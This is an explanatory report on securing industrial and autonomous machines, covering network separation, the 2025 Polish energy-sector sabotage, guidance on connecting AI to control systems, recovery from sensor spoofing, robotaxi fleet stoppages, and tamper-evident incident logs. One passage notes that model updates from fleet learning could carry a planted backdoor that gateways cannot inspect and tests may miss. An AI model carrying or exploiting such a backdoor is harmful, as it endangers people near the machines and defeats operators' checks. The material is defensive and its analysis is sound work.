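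Firewalls do similar work on ordinary computer networks. The simplest check only addresses and the type of service. More capable ones track each connection, so they can admit replies to requests from inside the network, and some also inspect the contents of each message. Firewalls that inspect contents can let a monitoring program read a valve's position but not change it. They must decrypt encrypted messages to inspect them, which makes the firewall a valuable target.

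An intruder with read-only access can still gather information. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports on an August 2026 US government advisory about attackers who searched for industrial controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated. The attackers used AI to help write tools that imitated legitimate monitoring software, and the agencies believe the attackers were studying the equipment to prepare for later attacks.

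A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction. One common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so no change of settings can reverse it. A plant can send its measurements out through a diode, and nobody outside can send a command back through the same link. The receiver can't confirm that data arrived, so the sender has to send the data more than once or add error-correcting data. A diode doesn't stop an attack through a USB stick or a forgotten modem, or a false measurement travelling in the permitted direction. If it points inwards, harmful files can pass through it as easily as good ones. NCSC advises against using two diodes, one for each direction, and relying on software on the protected side to check what comes in.

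The approach called zero trust assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, so it checks identity on each connection as well as guarding the edge. A temperature sensor, for instance, could be allowed to contact its own controller but no other device in the same zone. The checks don't stop someone with a stolen password or a genuine device running malicious software, and many older controllers cannot prove their identity. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) is the US government's guide to using zero trust in control systems. 24x7 Magazine quotes its warning that "blanket application" of office-network tools to these systems is neither reasonable nor feasible.

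### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers sabotaged at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, they entered through the one device at each site that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its login page was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second form of identification. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites.

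The attackers damaged the controllers that link each site's substation to the grid operator, by loading corrupted software or deleting files. They also disabled protection relays in two cases, wiped some operator computers and cut off the converters that connect older equipment to the network. Many of these devices still had their default passwords. Some controllers could have checked the signature on new software, but nobody had switched that function on. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

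The farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people, but security software blocked the attempt.

Many of the farms had divided their networks into subnets. But the device that enforced the divisions also handled remote access, so an intruder with administrator rights on it could reach every subnet or rewrite the rules. As in the Jeep, the intruder controlled the barrier. A separate firewall for the substation's controllers, with an administration page unreachable from the remote-access network, would have left the intruder with another barrier to break.

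In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The attack did interrupt generation there, stopping a steam turbine and the treatment of process water, but operators restored the plant quickly and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the path from a wind farm to this plant. The farm had a cellular router that communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network, separate from the internet. The operator required a simple serial link between the router and the farm's controller, which limited what could pass between them. But no requirement covered the router's administration interface, which the farm had connected to the compromised firewall. The private network was configured to let any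 device connect to any other, so the attackers could reach other customers' devices from the router. One was a controller at the heat and power plant. It still had its default password and was connected directly to the plant's control systems.

The attackers spent a week exploring the plant's network before they acted. On the day of the attack, staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still connected, and at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack through a private mobile network, but it found that the same open configuration is common in Poland. It recommends blocking connections between customers' devices. If a plant's owner cannot check how such a network is set up, it recommends trusting the network no more than the internet. Many logs were lost, so some steps of the attack are uncertain, including how the attackers obtained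 the router's password.

### Official guidance on connecting AI

Connecting an AI system to a control network usually adds another path into the network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, recommends that the control network push data out to the AI system without giving the system permanent access to the network. It also recommends sending data for business networks through one-way transfers and a storage area that keeps an audit trail.

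The agencies distinguish between small predictive models, which already run on some industrial controllers, and large language models, which mostly work on the business side with exported data. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their voluntary guidance also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

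Human approval suits a water plant where a model proposes a new pump setting once an hour, but nobody can approve the steering corrections a warehouse robot makes ten times a second. In the warehouse, a person could approve each new model, map or speed limit before the robots use it, and fixed limits could constrain the individual movements.

NCSC's principles apply to any connection, including one to an AI service. The owner should record why each connection is necessary and which senior person is responsible for its risk. Devices inside the control network should start all connections, and outsiders should go through an intermediary in the buffer zone, with access only while they need it. Analysis systems should be able to observe equipment but not command it. NCSC also asks for a tested plan for disconnecting the site. Dividing the network may allow the owner to cut off one compromised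 supplier instead of disconnecting everything. The machines must be able to continue or stop safely without the lost connection.

The standard US handbook, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), is older than this guidance. NIST began revising it in January with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which proposes new or expanded material on AI, cloud services and zero trust. Two more recent documents are narrower. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies from five countries advise introducing AI agents (programs that act on their own) in small steps and under human oversight. In October, the US National Security Agency urged owners of military and national-security control systems to verify users, devices and communications continuously, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines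 Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

### Updates, cloud models and fleet learning

Manufacturers can object that modern machines depend on the connections these rules restrict. The Jeep recall supports this objection for software updates, because Fiat Chrysler had to rely on USB sticks and dealers to repair 1.4 million vehicles. Such slow updates leave old software in place, which makes a closed network easy to attack once someone gets in.

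A divided network can still receive updates. In the warehouse, fleet control can collect a signed update from the exchange zone and pass it to parked robots. Installing it on five robots first limits the damage if it is faulty. Fleet control opens the connection from inside, but the file still comes from outside, so the robots depend on the signature check and on the security of the manufacturer that signed the file.

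Cloud models are poorly suited to fast control. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre during a half-second wait for an answer, and it needs a local program for when the connection fails. A cloud service can plan the day's work or predict which motor will wear out, and its advice can pass through the exchange zone the same way an order does. Some products with built-in AI may not work without a permanent internet connection. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask about this and to make sure they can turn AI features off.

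In fleet learning, the manufacturer trains a better model on data from many machines. If each of the 100 robots records 2 gigabytes a day, sending all 200 gigabytes through a one-way link of 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. Sending the improved model back to the robots is harder to secure, because the model is a file of millions of numbers and a gateway cannot inspect them for a planted backdoor the way it can check that a speed limit is below 2 metres per second. Testing the model on a separate set of robots reduces this risk, but the tests may not trigger the backdoor.

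The objection is strongest for machines that need a remote operator to steer them when they get stuck, because live steering requires commands from outside. An owner can open that connection only when the machine requests it, close it afterwards, limit the machine to walking pace while it is open, and keep the machine's own obstacle detection on. Someone who takes over the operator's computer while the connection is open can still steer the machine slowly anywhere the obstacle detection allows.

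## What the machine does when it stops trusting an input

A machine that has rejected a sensor's readings or lost its remote operator is usually still moving. A drone that discards a false satellite position still has to fly to a destination or land, and the people below it are safe only if its remaining sensors are good enough for that.

### From the alarm to a safe state

Suppose a spoofer slowly shifts the position that a delivery drone gets from its satellite receiver in flight. The residual test raises an alarm. The software must then find the cause, because a bad accelerometer or a gust of wind could trigger the same alarm. Once it identifies the satellite receiver as the source, it leaves the receiver's readings out of its position estimate and undoes the shift they have already caused. The drone continues on its motion sensors, barometer and camera. If these can't support the rest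 of the flight, the drone goes to a minimal risk condition, such as standing on clear ground with its motors off.

Identifying which input to distrust is often the hardest step. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack. Suppose the probability starts at 1% for a camera, and a check raises an alarm 90% of the time during an attack and 5% of the time otherwise. One alarm raises the probability to 15%, two in a row to 77% and three to 98%. This calculation assumes the alarms are independent, but false alarms often come in runs, which the method allows for.

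If the probability that a sensor's readings are false stays in the middle, the software can command a small test movement that should produce different readings depending on whether they are false. The movement has to be safe either way. Andersson and Dán tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, where it clearly outperformed the alternatives, especially in long attacks. A drone has many more sensors and less room for test movements.

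### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it responds to a failure by stopping, as a factory robot can do within a fraction of a second. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure. Between normal operation and the minimal risk condition, a machine usually has degraded modes in which it does less but needs fewer inputs.

| Machine and lost input | Degraded mode | Minimal risk condition |
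|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot, safety scanner | None near people | Stopped with brakes on |
| Driverless car, one side camera | Lower speed, no lane changes towards that side | Parked out of traffic |
| Multicopter, satellite position | Holds height and stays level, but drifts with the wind | Landed |
| Airliner, airspeed | Pilots set a pitch angle and engine power known to give a safe speed | Landed at an airport |
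| Chemical reactor, one temperature sensor | Reduced feed | Feed and heating off, cooling on |

The reactor's safe state keeps the cooling running, so cutting all power would be the wrong response. Landing a drone is not always safe either. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) warns that it may come down in a dangerous place or where the attacker can take it.

Keeping a machine running after a sensor fails takes more redundancy than stopping it. An aircraft with three airspeed sensors can reject one that disagrees with the other two and keep flying. If the remaining two then disagree, the computer can't tell which is wrong and has to disable every function that needs airspeed, much as Boeing's revised MCAS switches off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree.

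### The time available

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 6 metres in the 400 milliseconds it might need to detect a false input and switch to its backup. Waiting for three bad frames from a sensor that delivers ten a second takes 300 of those milliseconds. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres, so the car needs a total of 28.5 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second it needs 102 metres, including 12 for detection and switching.

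ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and react to it in less time than that. Suppose a fault hides a stationary truck 40 metres ahead, and count the moment when braking can no longer prevent the crash as the hazardous event. If the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, it has 17.5 metres to spare, or 1.17 seconds at 15 metres per second, so detecting the fault and reacting within 400 milliseconds is fast enough.

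Steering faults often leave less time to respond. A false steering command that accelerates the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared moves it 0.24 metres in 400 milliseconds and 1.5 metres in a second, which can put it in the next lane.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, which occur at random moments, but an attacker can wait until the truck is 25 metres away. The car then has only 2.5 metres, or 0.17 seconds, to spare, so the same 400 milliseconds is too slow. A larger following distance helps, as does a second sensor that still detects the truck.

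### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets a machine use a controller that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network. A much simpler, verified controller runs alongside it, and a monitor switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, uses a preset roll and pull-up as its backup, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

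*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states, R, as those from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A drone 3 metres up and sinking at 4 metres per second has not crashed, but its state is not recoverable if the simple controller can decelerate it at no more than 2 metres per second squared, because it would need 4 metres to stop.

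At each step, the monitor uses a motion model f to predict where the complex controller's command u would take the machine from its present state x. It switches if

f(x, u) ∉ R

that is, if the predicted state is not recoverable. Suppose the drone is sinking at 4 metres per second and the complex controller orders it to speed up by 2 metres per second squared. After a step of 0.1 seconds, it will be sinking at 4.2 metres per second, need 4.41 metres to stop and have lost 0.41 metres of height. The monitor therefore has to switch if the drone is below 4.82 metres. When the model can't predict the next state exactly, engineers shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one step.

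The handover also takes time. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) applies a related method to a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain and allows half a second for the backup to take over. At 4 metres per second, the drone would travel another 2 metres in that time.

R is hard to work out when the machine is complicated. The simple controller takes over needlessly if engineers make R too small, and too late if they make it too large.

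The design fails if both controllers and the monitor rely on the same false sensor. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. If the drone's lidar reads 20 metres too high, the monitor uses a height of 24 metres when the true height is 4, and it leaves the complex controller in charge. Switching to the simple controller would not help, because it would also start braking too late. The proof that the simple controller is safe applies to the machine's true state, which the monitor no longer has.

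The monitor and the simple controller need at least one sensor of their own, preferably of a different kind. Engineers can add a sensor's known error limit to the safety margin, but a spoofer can push the error past that limit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run in every control cycle, so they would lose it if the operating system they share with the complex controller crashed.

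### Replacing the sensor with a prediction

A machine that has isolated a sensor can put a prediction in its place, sometimes called a virtual sensor. The prediction has to start from a correct state, and by the time an alarm sounds the attack may already have shifted the estimate. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, solve this with a system called DeLorean, which saves the vehicle's states in successive time windows. When an alarm sounds, it discards the current window and goes back to the last state of the window before. From there it calculates forward to the present with a motion model:

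x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Here x is the state and u is the command given at that time. DeLorean uses the calculated values only to replace readings from the sensors giving false data, and takes everything else from the sensors that still work.

The window has to be long enough for the detector to catch a slow attack within it, or the saved state will already be false. But a longer window means an older starting point, and the error of a prediction grows quickly. Suppose a drone has lost its satellite position and its gyroscope has a bias of ω. The computed tilt is then wrong by ωt after t seconds, so the software mistakes part of gravity, g, for sideways acceleration. The position error is

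gωt³/6

If nothing corrects it, a gyroscope bias of a hundredth of a degree per second produces a position error of 1 metre after 15 seconds, 7.7 metres after 30 and 62 metres after a minute. If the saved state is 15 seconds old when the alarm sounds and the attack lasts another 15, the drone's position estimate will be off by 7.7 metres when the attack ends. A prediction from motor commands alone is usually worse, because it doesn't account for wind.

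Discarding more sensors than necessary also does harm. In one test, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues attacked two of a drone's five types of sensor while it used an earlier recovery method that ignores all five. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. In a second attack, during landing, it came down 15 metres from its target and took about 20 seconds longer.

### How well recovery works

DeLorean identified attacked sensors correctly 96% of the time, with 5% false positives, and recovered the vehicle in 93% of cases. The tests covered four real vehicles and two simulated ones. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle neither crashed nor stalled and finished within 10 metres of its destination.

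SpecGuard, a later system from the same laboratory, uses a neural network trained in simulation to recover the vehicle without breaking rules such as keeping 5 metres from obstacles. It recovered simulated vehicles in 92.1% of missions with sudden attacks and 90.4% with slow ones. Five earlier methods managed between 37.5% and 46% against the sudden attacks. DeLorean, one of the five, had about half the recovery rate reported in its own study, probably in part because the test conditions differed. The original tests assumed a path without obstacles, while 81% of DeLorean's failures in the new tests were collisions. The new tests also required the vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its last waypoint instead of 10.

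On real hardware, SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a ground rover in all 20. Each mission lasted one to three minutes. With so few flights, the drone's true recovery rate could be from about 70% to 97%. Dash and colleagues injected the false values in software and attacked only one type of sensor at a time.

*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) reports an experiment in which a vehicle was made to lose the line it was following 119 times. It found the line again 103 times (86.6%), typically after 3.26 seconds, though one recovery in ten took more than 7 seconds. The experiment tested a loss of visual input without an attacker. The delay would be acceptable for a slow vehicle but not for a car in traffic.

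*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated a spoofer that shifted the positions of a whole drone swarm by up to 1 centimetre per second for 400 seconds. Without recovery, the error reached 3.6 metres. With recovery, it stayed near half a metre, because some of the drones had another absolute position reference and the rest measured their distance to those drones. Such an outside reference stops the error from growing with time, which a prediction can't do.

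### False alarms and forced stops

If a monitor raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours, a single car rarely stops needlessly. In a fleet of 2,500 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the same rate produces 25 needless stops a day, or 500 if every car has 20 such monitors. Each stop delays passengers and may cause a rear-end collision.

A graded response is less disruptive. On the first alarm, the car could slow from 15 to 10 metres per second, which cuts its braking distance from 22.5 metres to 10 and gives the software time to check whether the alarm is genuine. Requiring a separate diagnosis before recovery also helps. DeLorean started a quarter as many needless recoveries as three simpler diagnosis methods.

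An attacker can also cause the stop on purpose. This is easier than steering a machine undetected, because the machine only has to detect the attack. Jamming works on a car that stops whenever it loses a signal, and a forged stop command works on a machine that doesn't authenticate it, as with the Polish trains. One car stopped at the kerb is a nuisance, but hundreds stopped across a city can block ambulances.

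### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Nobody had attacked the cars, and their own sensors were working.

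Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm that day and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

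Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a narrower count of 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. CBS News blames lost mobile phone coverage, while Waymo's account mentions only the number of requests.

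Having a car ask a person for help can work for one car but fail when a whole fleet has the same problem at once. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people assist its cars worldwide at any one time. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. At 180 requests a minute, 400 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request would take almost three minutes to reach a person.

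The stopped cars were also hard to move. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests for help.

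### Stopped in the middle lane

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with cars passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese trade article, says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered their minimal-risk procedure, and that other vehicles ran into some of them. If this is right, the procedure put passengers in more danger than driving on to the next exit would have.

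The same article reports that a draft Chinese national standard will require automated cars to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with their onboard systems. Attackers could then no longer halt the fleet simply by jamming the mobile network. The cars would still need somewhere to stop, so operators should test what happens when every car in a district loses the same input and looks for a parking space at the same time.

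### When to use the sensor again

When a sensor reads normally again, it may have recovered, or the attacker may have paused. SpecGuard switches back to the normal controller as soon as its detector indicates that the attack has subsided. An attacker could exploit this by switching the false signal on and off to keep the machine changing modes.

A waiting time prevents rapid switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the simple controller to stabilise the machine for a set time before the complex one takes over again. The software could also apply a stricter limit for readmitting a suspect sensor than for excluding it. For example, it might exclude a satellite receiver when its residual exceeds 2 metres, readmit it only after the residual has stayed below 1 metre for a minute, and double the waiting time after each relapse.

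The comparison works only if the reference is still accurate. After navigating by its motion sensors for 30 seconds, the drone with the biased gyroscope may be 7.7 metres from its estimated position, so a genuine satellite reading would fail a 1-metre test. Widening the limit to 10 metres would accept the genuine reading, but also a false one several metres off. A landmark recognised by the camera, or a distance measured to a known radio beacon, would be a much better reference. Until it has one, the drone can record the satellite readings without steering by them.

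Waiting a set time is not always enough before using a sensor again. A camera blinded by low sun can go back into use once the car has turned and the camera's images agree with the radar again. A height sensor that gave a false reading for no known reason should stay out of use until someone has inspected it, even if it has worked perfectly since. If an intruder may have copied a sensor's key, the owner has to replace the key first, because the intruder could forge good readings. The software should keep these exclusions through a restart, because otherwise switching the machine off and on would put the suspect sensor back into use.

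## Recording enough to reconstruct an incident

After a car swerves or a drone falls, an accident investigator has to find out why, just as a workshop has to find out why a height sensor gave a false reading before putting it back into use. The cause may be a fault, a spoofed sensor, a forged command or the controller's own decision, and each needs a different remedy. Replacing a sensor, for example, doesn't stop someone from forging commands with a stolen key.

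### Telling the four causes apart

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on a clear motorway and a lorry hits it from behind. The table shows what the car's records would typically contain in each case.

| Record | Fault | Spoofed sensor | Forged command | Controller's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Stuck values, gaps or a constant offset | Plausible data that other sensors contradict | Normal | Normal |
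| Health flags | Often set | Usually clear | Usually clear | Clear |
| Residuals | Large or drifting | Large, or small but always on one side of zero | Small, unless the model predicts from the controller's own output | Small |
| Calibration and software versions | Sometimes wrong or out of date | As approved | As approved, unless the intruder changed them | As approved |
| Commands, with sender and authentication result | Genuine | Genuine | A failed check, or a valid tag on a command that the sender never logged | Genuine |
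| Controller output | Reasonable for the false reading | Reasonable for the false reading | Differs from what the brakes received | Wrong for correct readings |
| Actuator feedback | Matches the output, unless the brakes are faulty | Matches the output | Matches the forged command | Matches the output |
| Mode changes | Often a switch to a backup | Often none | Sometimes a change with no recorded reason | Show which controller was in charge |

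The investigator can work backwards from the brakes. If the brakes received a command that the planning software never issued, someone forged the command or noise corrupted it on the way. Noise almost never produces a valid authentication tag, so a valid tag suggests an intruder with the key. If the planning software did issue the command, the investigator can check its list of objects. A stationary car that is on the list but not in the camera images or radar data suggests a false lidar reading. If the list was correct and the road was clear, the fault lies in the planning software.

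A fault and a spoofed sensor are the hardest causes to tell apart, since both can leave the same points in the lidar data. Records from earlier in the processing chain help. For a satellite receiver, the signal strength of each satellite and the amplifier's gain are more useful than the computed position, because they can reveal a spoofer's transmitter. Records from a second sensor also help. The flight recorder of Lion Air Flight 610 stored the readings of both angle-of-attack vanes, so investigators could see the 21-degree difference between them. Sometimes the evidence fits both explanations, and the investigator has to leave the cause open.

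When the controller is a neural network, its output alone doesn't show what led to the decision. Investigators can rerun the network on the recorded input with a suspicious cluster of lidar points removed and see whether it still commands the car to brake. To do this, they need the exact weights and software version, the original data with their timing, and any random numbers the software used.

### How much data to keep

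The original data are large. An 8-megapixel camera that produces 2.88 billion bits per second fills

2.88 × 10⁹ × 30 / 8 = 10.8 gigabytes

in 30 seconds. One 32-byte hash for each of the 900 frames takes only 28,800 bytes, or about 29 kilobytes. The hashes prove that a surviving image is unchanged, but nobody can recover an image from its hash. If the images are gone, the hashes can't show whether there was a pedestrian in them.

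Compressing the video to a hundredth of its size reduces it to 108 megabytes. A pedestrian is still visible in the compressed video, but compression may remove the faint pattern that misled a neural network. A recorder could therefore keep compressed video of the whole period plus two raw frames a second, which add 720 megabytes. The compressed file needs its own hash because it does not match the hashes of the raw frames.

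Recording everything to permanent memory would take 13 terabytes in a ten-hour day and soon wear the memory out. Recorders usually write to a temporary memory instead, which they continually overwrite. When an event such as a collision triggers the recorder, it copies the temporary memory to permanent storage. Copying needs power, which the crash may have cut off. At 1 gigabyte per second, saving the 10.8 gigabytes in temporary memory takes about 11 seconds. The permanent memory may also have to survive a fire. In February 2026 the UN working group on vehicle recorders had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

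A 30-second recording is no use for reconstructing an attack in which a spoofer shifts a ship's position estimate over an hour, because the estimate is already false when the recording begins. A second, slower log can cover this. Logging a hundred 4-byte values once per second, such as residuals, signal strengths and sensor corrections, takes only 35 megabytes a day.

### When clocks disagree

The records come from several computers, each with its own clock. A quartz clock with an error of 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.18 seconds an hour. That is enough to reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. In this example, the brake controller's clock is 0.1 seconds slow:

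| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar software reports an obstacle | 14:05:12.370 | 14:05:12.370 |
| Planning computer sends command 1,001 | 14:05:12.420 | 14:05:12.420 |
| Brake controller receives command 1,001 | 14:05:12.421 | 14:05:12.321 |
| Brakes engage | 14:05:12.450 | 14:05:12.350 |

In the log, the brakes engage before the obstacle appears and before the planning computer sends any command. An investigator who trusted the timestamps would suspect a forged command or a defective brake controller, but the real cause was the detection of an obstacle that wasn't there.

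Computers prevent this by exchanging timed messages. The planning computer notes when it sends a message (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄), and the brake controller notes when it receives the message (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). The brake controller's clock error is

θ = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

If the reply leaves at 12.322 by the brake controller's clock and arrives at 12.423 by the planning computer's, the estimated clock offset is (−0.099 − 0.101)/2 = −0.1 seconds. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long, so an attacker who delays messages in one direction by 20 milliseconds shifts the result by 10 milliseconds.

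Investigators can also correct the times afterwards, because no message arrives before its sender transmits it. In the example, the command and its reply prove that the brake controller's clock was between 99 and 101 milliseconds slow. For this, each computer has to log each message's number when it sends or receives it.

If a car takes the time from a satellite receiver, a spoofer can shift the log's timestamps along with the car's reported position. Each entry should also contain the time since start-up, taken from a counter that no outside signal can change, and the log should record every clock correction.

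### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who forged a command has a reason to delete the record of it, and so may an owner or manufacturer facing a claim for damages. A hash chain makes such changes visible by linking each log entry mᵢ to all the earlier ones:

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, the entry no longer matches its hash, h₄₀₀, and correcting h₄₀₀ makes it inconsistent with h₄₀₁. However, the hash function is public and needs no key, so whoever controls the recorder can recompute all 601 values from h₄₀₀ onwards and leave a false log that passes every check. Deleting the last ten entries doesn't even require recomputing hashes, because the first 990 entries still form a valid chain.

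The latest hash must therefore also be stored somewhere that the person altering the log can't reach. If the car sends it to an outside server every ten seconds, changes to log entries more than ten seconds old can be detected. The last ten seconds before a crash matter most, so a second computer in the car should receive each new hash immediately. The outside copy should go to an independent body, such as an insurer or regulator, because a copy on the manufacturer's server doesn't protect against tampering by the manufacturer. The independent body can hold the 32-byte hash without learning where the car has been.

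A ship or drone may have no connection for hours. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log for such cases that authenticates each entry with a new key. The recorder hashes the current key to produce the next one, then erases the current key. An intruder who takes over the recorder finds only the latest key and can't recover the earlier ones to forge past entries. The owner stores the first key securely and can recompute the rest to check the log.

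Once a recorder is compromised, though, it can write invented entries and chain them correctly. Attesting its software at start-up does not catch an intruder who gets in later. Having each sensor and controller number and sign its own messages before they reach the recorder helps. The recorder can still leave messages out, but this creates a gap in the numbers, and it can't invent messages without the signing keys. MACs are enough only if the recorder doesn't hold the MAC keys. A second recorder on a separate computer gives investigators another log to compare with the first.

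### What the rules require

The oldest of the current rules, US regulation 49 CFR Part 563, deals with ordinary crashes. It standardises event data recorders, which are small memory devices usually built into the airbag controller. It does not require carmakers to fit them, but a safety group estimates that more than 99% of new vehicles have one. The recorder stores speed, braking, accelerator position, seat belt use and similar data around a crash. The regulation's definition excludes audio and video, and recorders do not have to store location or time of day.

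In 2006, NHTSA's regulation required event data recorders to capture 5 seconds of data before a crash, at two samples a second. A 2022 study found that these recordings often missed critical manoeuvres at junctions or when cars left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the record covers the last 400 metres instead of the last 100, with a sample every 2 metres instead of every 10.

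NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule published in May, postponed the change. A quarter of a manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and vehicles built in several stages or altered have until 2033. Carmakers argued for the delay mainly on hardware grounds. A parts suppliers' association said that saving more data may take larger capacitors to supply power during the crash, which can mean a new circuit board, a new housing and new crash tests. Memory is not much of an obstacle, since ten quantities of 2 bytes each would fill only 4 kilobytes in 20 seconds. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety replied that the change needed little more than software and some extra memory, and that full compliance would come more than a decade after Congress's deadline.

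The longer record will help investigators see how a driver reacted. It will do little to expose spoofing, because it can show that the car braked but not the false obstacle it braked for.

NHTSA's separate crash-reporting order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving and driver assistance and took effect on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes, including fatal ones, if the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* (2025), which also reported a plan to make the order permanent. In May 2026, NHTSA asked in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for another three years. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*,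 Consumer Reports calls mandatory reports essential to oversight. But a report contains only what the company has found out, so it would omit a spoofing attack that the company missed. NHTSA also says that companies have confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports.

UN vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, distinguish two kinds of recorder. Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, and its text on EUR-Lex excludes location, driver information, and the date and time of the event from the recorded data. This protects privacy, but it also means that investigators cannot use the recorder to match a strange satellite position with reports of interference in the same place that day. The other kind is a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company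 TRL, explains that a DSSAD helps establish whether a person or the system was driving and whether the system followed the right procedure when it fell back to a minimal risk condition.

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in January 2021 and was the first UN rule to require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It requires a time-stamped entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or has a severe failure. It allows the timestamps to be off by up to a second, which is accurate enough to show who was driving but not to order events that occur 80 milliseconds apart on two computers.

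On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must carry a DSSAD and that manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on the road. The working group's guidance document calls for time-stamped events, as well as vehicle dynamics and sensor information from around the time of a collision. An April proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. An investigator could use those images to check whether an obstacle in the lidar's list of objects was there. At the camera's raw data rate, 14 seconds of images would take up 5 gigabytes.

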